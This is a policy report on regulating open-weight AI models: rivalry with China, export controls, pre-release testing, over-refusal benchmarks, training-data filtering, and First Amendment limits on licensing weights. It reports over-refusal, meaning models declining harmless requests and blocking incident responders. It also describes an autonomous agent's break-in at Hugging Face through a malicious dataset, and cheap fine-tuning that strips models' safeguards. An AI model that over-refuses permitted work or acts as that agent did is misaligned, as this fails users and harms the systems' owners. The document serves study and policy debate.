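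At least one of the four ideas, the security advisory, seems to have returned. Officials dropped it in 2025, but in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that the House committees used in their investigation of Chinese models. A source told Axios that what was happening was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Almost no restrictions of this kind would appear in a list of laws and vetoes.

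The severity threshold has hardly moved. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft used the same figures a year later, and the FRONTIER Act also sets its threshold at about 50 people. Legislators have proposed stronger powers over such disasters without extending those powers to lesser harms. This is evidence that the limits are not widening in subject or severity, though the safety advocates who criticised Anthropic's draft want the threshold moved.

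### Separating safety from rivalry

One way to distinguish the reasons is to ask whether each would still apply if an American company published identical weights. The argument that criminals can hack with a model would still apply, but the argument that Moonshot copied Anthropic's work and the fear of depending on China would not. The concern about a hidden flaw planted by the developer would partly apply, since an American company could plant one too but has less reason to do it on Beijing's behalf.

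By this test, much of the case against Chinese models concerns rivalry. Four of the House Homeland Security Committee's five findings cover how widely Americans use the models, why they choose them, how Chinese companies copied American models, and China's strategy of making other countries dependent. Only the fifth is mainly about risk from the models themselves. The timing also suggests rivalry, because pressure for a ban rose with K3's popularity in July, the same month that government testers found the model well behind at hacking.

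The safety argument for restricting open weights grew stronger in the autumn. The House report cites a finding by the American standards agency NIST that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable open model yet at hacking, and estimates that anyone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks used a Chinese testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the attack is an example of the harm that supporters of restrictions had predicted. It doesn't show how much the model contributed, since hackers stole from banks before open models existed.

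The argument about rivalry with China has also changed direction, though the proposed remedy has stayed much the same. In 2024 NTIA worried that American weights would help China. By 2026 the House committees worried that Chinese weights would spread through American companies, and Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper open alternative. The first worry is a reason to keep American models closed, while the second is a reason to publish more of them. A government could act on both only by restricting foreign models and subsidising domestic ones, which is roughly what the House report recommends.

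Trade also affects when officials act. In June the Commerce Department postponed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to the Shenzhen bulletin. Whatever the reason for that delay, if officials use the list as a bargaining tool, it will not closely reflect how dangerous particular models are.

### What a ban could reach

The House report compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. It concedes that models are harder to trace, because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing where it came from. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban at all.

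How well export controls work after a model's weights are published depends on whom they are meant to stop. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Large models need expensive hardware, so most businesses use them through cloud companies, which a government can regulate. It can also regulate its own purchases and the sites that distribute the weights. It has little control over a small model on a home computer or a large one on rented machines abroad.

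Suppose law-abiding companies account for 95% of the use of some Chinese model in America, and criminals for 5%. A ban that every company obeyed and every criminal ignored would greatly reduce dependence on China, because it would cut use by 95%, but it would not prevent any crimes, such as hacking. A real ban would prevent somewhat more crime, because some criminals would give up once the model was harder to find. Still, supporters of a ban should say whether they want to reduce dependence on China or stop hackers, since success at the first could be mistaken for success at the second.

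The Entity List has a similar weakness. Zhipu was already on it when it published GLM-5.3, so a listing alone doesn't prevent publication or downloads. It may well deter companies with legal departments from using the model, which again serves the commercial aim better than the safety aim.

Acting before a model's weights are published is more promising than acting afterwards, because few organisations can train a leading model. But an American rule would leave Chinese models available, which is Hedlin's objection to a ban. If China's licensing office also started refusing the most dangerous releases, the two countries could together control most of the supply before publication.

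### Testing before release

Some opponents of a ban would still require models to pass a test before entering the market. Maloy defended the SAFE AI outline by arguing that companies building the most powerful systems should show they have "done their homework" before wide use, and the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose follow the same logic. Unlike a ban on Chinese models, a test can treat American and Chinese models alike. It also ties the restriction to measured danger, so harmless models would be allowed regardless of who made them. Foreign developers seeking American customers would have a reason to submit their models, because cloud companies would want to host only those that had passed.

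Critics reply that such rules favour closed developers even when they apply equally to all developers. Masnick argues in a July article that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open weights but wants to forbid everything that makes them good. Sacks calls the leading closed laboratories a duopoly using the government against its competition.

They are right that the effect is to favor closed models, whatever the motive. Suppose a model fails if it completes more than 10% of a set of simulated attacks. A closed model that could complete 60% might complete only 2% with its filters on, and it passes because its developer can keep them on. An open model with the same ability has to pass without filters, because users can remove them. Its developer must make the model itself less capable or not publish it. The closed company therefore sells the stronger product, even though the test measures real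 risk in both cases.

Testing open models with their safeguards on would measure a version that attackers don't use, so it would be better to keep the threshold high and limit the test to a few severe dangers. The government could also pay for the tests, so that the cost doesn't exclude universities, and promise an answer within a fixed time.

A test of marginal risk would help too, but it would make American developers of the most capable open models wait until a Chinese company had published an equivalent. How long they waited would depend on whether the Chinese government kept granting licences automatically. If it did, the test would mostly delay American developers while the same abilities arrived from China. If it started refusing licences for China's strongest models, the delay could protect people, and American developers would no longer lose the market by waiting.

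## Experiments on how precisely harm can be identified and restricted

Anyone who tests a model before release has to decide which of its answers count as failures. Developers who train refusals or build filters make the same decision, usually by collecting examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Even a narrowly written rule can block a lot of harmless use if those labels are unreliable or if harmful and harmless requests look alike.

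### Disagreement over what is unsafe

The *DICES Dataset* (2023), short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, preserves disagreements between raters instead of labeling each answer with the majority view of a few people. It contains 1,340 chatbot conversations and more than 2.5 million ratings, or nearly 1,900 per conversation, counting each rater's answer to each question as a separate rating. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the questions covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy, and the researchers balanced the raters by demographic group.

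Large numbers of raters help because small panels give erratic results. If 30% of people consider an answer unsafe, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters will agree with them is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22.

A company that relied on three raters would therefore forbid about a fifth of such answers and allow the rest, even though the public is split in the same proportion over each of them. A filter trained on those labels would learn a partly arbitrary distinction. With 100 raters, a majority would vote against almost none of these answers.

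A bigger panel doesn't settle whose view should count, though. On a panel of 90 raters from a majority group and 10 from a minority, 9 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 might call an answer unsafe, so only 17% of the panel would object. A company that follows the majority of the whole panel would allow the answer, while one that forbids whatever most members of any group find unsafe would block it. Switching from the first policy to the second would widen a company's restrictions without changing its written definition of harm. The change would be easy to defend if the answer was a slur against the minority, but much harder if it criticized the minority's religious leaders.

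DICES could not fully separate sincere disagreement from noise, such as careless rating or badly designed questions. It also acknowledges that 1,340 conversations may be too few. The data are good evidence that a single label hides a range of opinion, but weaker evidence of how wide that range is on any particular subject.

Agreement figures can also flatter a definition when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 answers, but not the same 5. They agree on 90% of the answers and on none of the harmful ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

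α = 1 − (observed ÷ expected) = 1 − 0.10 ÷ (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.05.

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers agreed slightly less than they would have by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used alpha to check three AI judges that were classifying other models' answers, and flagged items for human review only when they scored below 0.5.

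### Harmless requests that models refuse

The first dedicated test of over-refusal, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A larger test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models tested on it, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examined six closed models and found that they now refuse few of the prompts in the classic over-refusal tests. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 still did not answer 23.6% of the harmless prompts in the harder portion of OR-Bench. All these tests deliberately use prompts that look suspicious, so none of them measures the share of ordinary requests that a model refuses. The results therefore don't establish either that over-refusal has almost disappeared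 or that it is severe in ordinary use.

Refusals are hard to count accurately. A program that looked for stock phrases, such as an apology, found that GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of a large pool of test prompts. A judge that considered the whole answer found 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then helped. For Claude Opus 5, the program counted too few refusals, 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%, because the model declined in a more conversational style.

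For open weights, the part of a system that refuses also matters. In the OR-Bench result for Opus 5, a filter outside the model blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself declined another 6.2%. Downloaded weights don't include such a filter, so if Anthropic published Opus 5's weights, over-refusal on this test could fall to as little as 6.2%. However, the model would probably decline some of the prompts that the filter now blocks first.

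RefusalBench tests 19 models, including open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta, on 141 biology prompts grouped in sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of protein design but for different targets. One set asks for a protein that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, then one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then one that binds to a toxin on the American government's list of dangerous agents. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models given the same prompts. Three models also failed to refuse 15 extra prompts that Weidener and colleagues thought any model should decline.

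The developer's home country didn't predict how often a model refused, although with only one European model and six Asian ones, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. The developer did matter, with the odds of refusal about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models. If another model refused 10% of prompts, an Anthropic model would refuse about 70%. Weidener and colleagues put the true figure between 6 and 78 times, a range that allows for how few models they tested. They attribute the gap mostly to Anthropic's hosted service rather than the model weights, because nearly all the refusals had the same stated reason.

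A model that refuses more prompts isn't necessarily better at telling risky ones from harmless ones. Youden's J measures this ability as the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of both scores 0, while one that refuses 85% of the risky prompts and 5% of the harmless ones scores 0.8. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Precise refusals are therefore possible on this kind of task, though most developers had not achieved them.

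Even the prompts in the riskiest group are legitimate research questions. A protein that binds to a toxin might be useful in an antidote or a detector. A high J shows that a model reacts to dangerous-sounding targets but does not show that its refusals prevent harm.

Precision also depends on the subject. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a safety test of models including Meta's open Llama 3.3 and closed models such as Gemini 3, found that the average model refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Some of the gap may exist because the harmless questions in some categories more closely resembled harmful ones. But it matches the pattern in written policies, which agree most about crimes with a clear victim and least about politics. If the pattern holds more generally, a developer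 that extends its refusals from crime to politics will refuse harmless questions on politics about four times as often as those on crime.

In SSP-Bench, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Grok's result suggests that developers can partly avoid this trade-off, but a government that rewarded only refusals of harmful prompts would probably also get more refusals of harmless ones.

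### Rare harms among many harmless requests

A filter can be very accurate and still block mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. The table shows how this share changes as the filter makes fewer mistakes.

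| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

At the 1% rate, the filter blocks 101 harmless requests for every harmful one. It is worth having only if stopping a harmful request does at least 101 times as much good as blocking a harmless one does damage. Stopping a request for help with a nerve agent could easily do that much good, but stopping a request for a crude joke could not. A developer therefore couldn't justify extending the filter from nerve agents to crude jokes, even if it were equally accurate for both.

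Over-refusal tests can't supply the 1% figure, because their prompts are much harder than ordinary ones. If 1% of harmless requests look as suspicious as the harder prompts in OR-Bench, and a service refuses 23.6% of those and no other harmless requests, it will wrongly refuse about 2,400 of every million harmless requests. Checking how many harmless requests look that suspicious requires access to real traffic, which the developer of an open model doesn't have.

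Open weights also worsen this tradeoff, because innocent users are less likely to remove a filter than people making harmful requests, since most innocent users rarely run into it. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful requests come from people who have switched to a copy without the filter, while everyone else keeps it. The filter now stops about 20 harmful requests and still blocks nearly 10,000 harmless ones, or about 500 for each harmful one.

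### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. To work out what it had done, the company's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. They then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

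A more accurate filter might not have helped, because an attacker and an investigator can submit exactly the same text. They differ in who they are and what they will do with the answer. A company that runs a hosted model can check customers' identities in advance. But according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered investigators a verified way around the safeguards. The developer of an open model can't check users' identities in advance, so it must either leave a capability in for everyone or try to remove it for everyone.

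Opponents of restrictions quickly cited the case. David Sacks, quoted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already handle. This argument from marginal risk works well for reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 had just done, but it doesn't extend to attacks that only the strongest closed models can carry out. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said that such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", which is true, but they let attackers do the same.

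In its own account, Hugging Face is more cautious than either man. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. At the time, it didn't know whether the attacker had used an open model or tricked a hosted one. A safeguard against hacking clearly obstructed a defender in this case, but one case can't show how often that happens.

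### Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese models refuse substantially more politically sensitive questions in Chinese than models from elsewhere do, according to a study by Pan and Xu that Weidener and colleagues cite. This is expected, given China's official list of forbidden content. Weidener and colleagues found no such national divide in biology. The two results suggest that the political limits in Chinese models have not spread to science in general, though the biology comparison was small.

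The hosted version of a Chinese model can be more restricted than the weights. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and then delete the text. A separate filter can do this, and the downloaded weights don't include it, though they do include any refusals or official phrases that DeepSeek trained into the model. A study that tests only the app will therefore tend to overstate the restrictions in the weights. Much of what users in China experience will be missed if only the weights are tested.

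Outsiders can also remove the limits trained into a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. Open weights thus have an advantage over a closed model with the same limits, because others can override the developer's definition of harm. But R1 1776 helps only people who know about it and can run it, or who use a service that does. It also replaces DeepSeek's judgement of what a fair answer is with Perplexity's.

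Counting refusals misses some restrictions. A model that answers a question by repeating the government's account of an event would count as unrestricted. Researchers therefore have to check what the answers contain, and they again face disagreements among raters.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Data filtering avoids the need to judge each request, because the model never learns the forbidden material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the others, they listed technical terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats and searched for documents that contained at least two of those terms.

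The stronger filter removed every document the word list flagged, which came to 8.42% of the text collection in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program in the final stage to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, so it removed only 4.96% in that stage. The second program therefore classified almost half of the documents flagged in that stage as harmless. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method discarded many benign documents.

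The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and language, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. On questions about the filtered subject that didn't offer a choice of answers, the filtered models scored close to chance. Those questions were based on an existing public test, which covers harmless knowledge of biology and laboratory techniques related to biological threats. The near-chance score therefore shows that the filter worked, but also that the model lost some ordinary knowledge of microbiology, which a vaccine researcher would notice sooner than most users.

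The models' missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened the main alternative, circuit breaking. That method trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

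Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of what each model was originally trained on, and anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good text to be harder, since the collection they used cost more than $200,000 to create along with its test questions. A truly dangerous collection might take more expertise to assemble.

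The filter could not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when given the abstract of the relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

A year later, Kyle O'Brien thought the paper might have painted "a too rosy picture". In an online post, O'Brien (2026) recalled assuming that an attacker who could already search for dangerous papers would gain little from a model that had read them. That assumption was reasonable for the chatbots of 2025, but models now carry out long tasks by themselves. A model that lacks a fact can look it up and then do the work. O'Brien, who can already program, still gains a great deal from having models run experiments.

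### Hacking, sex and politics

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because the skills for breaking into a program overlap with the skills for writing and repairing one. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI removed hacking material from both the training text and the practice tasks but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Moonshot had published the weights by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

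Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, it may publish more hacking ability whenever another company releases a stronger model. O'Brien considers the reduction weak and worries that headlines about it will reassure people too much. Casper and colleagues report that filtering proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suspect that results depend heavily on details developers seldom disclose.

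Filtering sexual content out of training data probably works poorly, at least for text models. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as facts about a virus, from propensities, such as a tendency to be rude. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text did not get models that reliably resisted attack. A model needs only ordinary knowledge of bodies and relationships to write a sexual story, and anyone who wants to retrain it can find thousands of free examples. Filtering might weaken an image model more, since it has to learn what a naked body looks like, but the missing pictures are just as easy to find.

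Political content falls on both sides of that distinction. Filtering could hardly stop a model from criticising governments, because the model could apply what it learned about one government to another. But the date, place and death toll of a particular massacre are precise facts, like the facts about a virus. None of these studies tested this, but a filter aimed at the names and places involved would probably work quite well, and would also remove much of the surrounding history.

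Data filtering might work better for a censor than for a safety team. Someone who wants to build a weapon knows what is missing and can give the model the relevant papers, but a student who has never heard of the massacre doesn't know to ask about it or supply an article. The student also gets an incomplete answer instead of a refusal. Ball and Hackemann's concern that safety methods also serve censors is therefore most serious for data filtering, since it is the method that holds up best in open-weight models.

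### Measuring change over time

To find out whether limits are widening, researchers have to give successive models the same prompts and score the answers the same way. Weidener and colleagues did this for several versions of Claude, Anthropic's closed model. Claude Opus 4.7 was clearly less precise than earlier versions. Its J score was 65% lower, and it was no better at spotting the risky prompts. The spread among all 19 models describes only May 2026, so it can't show whether refusals had been rising or falling.

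Changes in the test can easily be mistaken for changes in the models. If a researcher had counted stock refusal phrases one year and read whole answers the next, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate would have appeared to fall by 12 percentage points even though the model had not changed. A good result on XSTest may also partly reflect the developer's familiarity with 250 public prompts. In *SSP-Bench*, models' results on XSTest had a weak negative correlation with their results on newly generated questions, so a model could improve on XSTest while refusing its users more often.

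Open weights make a proper study easier because a copy of a 2025 model will still behave the same way in 2030, whereas a company can change the filter on a hosted model at any time. Researchers could take every major release from a few developers and ask each model the same unpublished questions about politics, sex, biology and hacking. They should include factual questions to find the gaps in knowledge that data filtering leaves, and have the judges rescore some old answers each year.

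## Legal argument: whether courts would keep a licensing rule narrow

Better tests would help a careful regulator keep a limit on model weights narrow, but they wouldn't prevent a regulator from widening it. In the United States, a developer could ask a court to block a wider limit under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, and a licensing requirement for releasing weights would be such a rule if publishing weights counts as speech. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether it does.

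### Prior restraint and Freedman v. Maryland

Suppose 1,000 developers each publish a model in a year and 10 of the models are illegal. If the government punishes illegal releases afterwards, prosecutors have to find those 10 and prove their cases, and the other 990 developers may never deal with an official. If it requires licences, all 1,000 have to wait for approval. The public never sees what a rejected model could do, so it can't judge whether the rejection was wise. An official who approves a harmful model will be blamed for it, while few people will hear about a harmless one that the official refused.

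For reasons like these, the Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) it overturned an order shutting down a scandal-mongering newspaper, though it said the government could block some publications, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat Stewart's phrase as the test for stopping a particular publication. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing system if it has procedural safeguards.

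Those safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction. The board had no deadline, a cinema owner who disagreed with it had to start the court case, and nothing guaranteed a quick ruling. A lawful system would have to meet three conditions:

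- the censor must prove that the film is one the Constitution doesn't protect, such as an obscene one;
- within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court;
- the court must decide promptly.

In a 1971 case about obscene photographs seized at the border, the Court gave customs officers 14 days to start a case and judges 60 days to decide it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it exempted content-neutral permit systems, which apply regardless of what the speaker wants to say, from these requirements. Officials running them still need reasonably clear standards, but they don't have to go to court themselves.

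The Freedman conditions govern procedure and do not limit how broadly a legislature defines harm. Maryland rewrote its procedure and kept licensing films until 1981. Judges narrowed obscenity law mainly by redefining obscenity.

### Are weights speech?

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) argues that a language model is data representing a body of speech, and that choosing the speech is an editorial judgement. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority indicated that a website's selection of other people's posts can be protected expression, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the selection of training text differently. A limit on language models would then face strict scrutiny,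 so the government would have to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. Paradis doesn't extend this argument to models of protein folding or the game of Go.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. Under this argument, the First Amendment protects a model's answers even if nobody counts as their speaker.

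On the other side, Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly instruct a machine. A programmer can read the short program that creates a small model, but even an expert can't read the resulting list of numbers. Rozenshtein borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

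Salib, also a law professor, argues separately that a chatbot's answers are no more its developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents', because a chatbot can express almost any opinion, including many its developer never considered. In Salib's view, the answers aren't the user's speech either, since asking a question doesn't make someone the author of the reply. Salib would still give models some weaker protection, because the First Amendment also limits how far the government can regulate tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. In Lawfare, Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield argue that a limit on hazardous models is lawful because it targets what the weights do, not what they express.

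Model weights are unreadable to people, but that is a weak reason to deny them protection. As Paradis points out, nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either. But unlike a disc, which plays a song that somebody wrote, a model can produce text that nobody has written or approved. The editorial argument is therefore stronger for a model trained to express a point of view than for one trained on much of the public internet.

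Kerr's padlock analogy is most persuasive when the government objects to an ability, such as hacking. It would be much less persuasive if the government banned a model for criticising the president, because the government would then be objecting to ideas that people might read. Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights could sometimes violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He adds that most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. That is true, but a clinic that has to keep patients' records on its own machines does need them.

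### Bernstein and the later code cases

The 1999 ruling for Daniel Bernstein, which the Ninth Circuit later withdrew, helps developers. The judges held that code can be speech even though it also operates a machine, and they rejected a licensing system that lacked safeguards like Freedman's.

The same ruling helps the government because the judges relied on evidence that cryptographers write and read source code to exchange ideas. People don't use weights that way. Weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. A trial judge had treated object code as protected language in 1996, but the appeals judges expressed no opinion on it because they had no evidence about its expressive uses. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the appeals court refused to protect object code.

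Two other appeals courts soon ruled on code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can express ideas to one another even in object code, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

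The ruling closest to a case on model weights is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which the Third Circuit decided on February 12, 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions for printing a gun, and a company that publishes such files sued. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, so whoever claims protection must show that people use the code to express something. Under the ruling, judges should consider what type of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. The company lost because its complaint didn't supply these facts.

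A business that released weights so customers could run a coding assistant would probably struggle under this test. A researcher who published a small model so colleagues could check a claim about how it represents grammar would have a better case, since the weights would be part of a scientific exchange.

| Ruling | Material | Result | Relevance to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 1999 (withdrawn) | Encryption source code | Licensing rule rejected | Functional code can be speech; object code left open |
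| Junger, 2000 | Encryption source code | Covered; returned to the lower court | Function matters only after a judge has accepted the code as speech |
| Corley, 2001 | Source and object code for unlocking DVDs | Covered, but ban upheld | Machine-readable code can convey ideas between programmers |
| Defense Distributed, 2026 | Files for printing guns | Case dismissed | The publisher must first show expressive use |

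None of these cases ended with a binding appeals ruling that struck down a limit on code. In *Junger* and *Corley*, the judges accepted code as speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test that requires a rule to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Four cases are a small sample, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the courts had finished reviewing them. Still, proving that weights are speech might not be enough to defeat a well-drafted limit.

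The Supreme Court may soon clarify the question. In August 2026, Blackman and Flores's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked it to review the gun-file case, arguing that the Third Circuit had contradicted *Junger*. The petition describes the files as "mere information stores" that don't run by themselves. A developer could say the same of weights, which also need separate software to run. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case. It could take the case only to settle a separate dispute over whether Texas or New Jersey was the right place to sue.

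Until a court decides a case about weights, these precedents are a weak guide to how courts would rule. A developer in Ohio could cite *Junger*, while one in New Jersey would have to pass Krause's test. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, the *Bernstein* opinion is not binding because it was withdrawn.

### A ban on weights "likely to cause serious harm"

Congress could forbid the release of weights "likely to cause serious harm" and require every developer to get a licence first. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution because, without them, courts could strike down the whole rule if they decide that weights are speech, including the part about nerve agents. If courts decide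 that weights aren't speech, the protections will have slowed the government down and perhaps stopped it from refusing some licences it wanted to refuse.

Mark and Scher give lawmakers similar advice, although they expect weights to go unprotected. Their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), is a fairly tentative guide. The group that published it describes it on the paper's page as a starting point outside the group's expertise.

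The table applies Freedman's conditions to the hypothetical ban, using a 30-day limit for the agency and the time limits for going to court from the customs case.

| Question | The ban as written | The ban with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Not stated, so probably an official | An official can approve, but only a judge can make a refusal last |
| By when? | No deadline | 30 days for the agency, 14 to go to court, 60 for the judge |
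| On what evidence? | The developer may have to prove that the model is safe | The government has to prove the danger with results the developer can challenge |
| With what appeal? | The developer has to sue, and the model stays unpublished meanwhile | The agency has to start the case, and the developer may publish if it misses the deadline |

These periods add up to 104 days. In early December 2026 the best open model trailed the best closed ones by about 93 days, so a developer who won in court could find that its model was already out of date. Shorter deadlines would reduce that problem but give testers less time. The penalty for a missed deadline is also more dangerous here than it was for films, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a court could stop a cinema from showing a film again. A judge might reasonably allow more time for a model that had already failed a preliminary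 test for biological weapons.

The word "likely" causes a different problem. A model with a 1% chance of helping to start a pandemic that kills a million people would cause 10,000 deaths on average, yet few people would call that harm likely. A model with a 90% chance of helping fraudsters steal $10 million would fit the wording better. Officials would want to stop the first model, so they would be tempted to read "likely" as "possible". They could then apply the same reading to fraud, defamation or anything else they considered serious, which would widen the ban without a change to its text.

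Congress could avoid this by naming each harm and the ability that triggers the ban, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. New Jersey's law was specific in this way, and the Third Circuit rejected the claim that it was too vague. A rule that said only "serious harm" would be much harder to defend. If weights are speech, it would also give officials the kind of unlimited discretion that the *Bernstein* judges objected to.

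Mark and Scher think that safety tests could be content-neutral because they aim to prevent dangerous conduct. But they concede that a test examining a model's text might count as content-based, which would trigger strict scrutiny. To show that the rule is narrow, they suggest modelling it on the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. That would make the rule's categories clearer, but it would also let two companies that sell closed models define harm for their open competitors.

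They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as evidence that courts will accept uncertain dangers. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack, even when the help was teaching them peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The comparison is imperfect because that case concerned help coordinated with particular groups, whereas a developer publishes weights for everyone.

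The First Amendment protects better against censorship of opinions than against the gradual tightening of a technical limit. If the agency extended its ban from nerve agents to political falsehoods, judges would have strong grounds to stop it, because the agency would be objecting to ideas. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a similar First Amendment obstacle to regulating the documents in which developers set out a model's values. Judges would have less reason to object if the agency lowered the capability threshold, covered hobbyists as well as companies, or added hacking to the ban after tests had shown a danger.

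### Private rules and informal pressure

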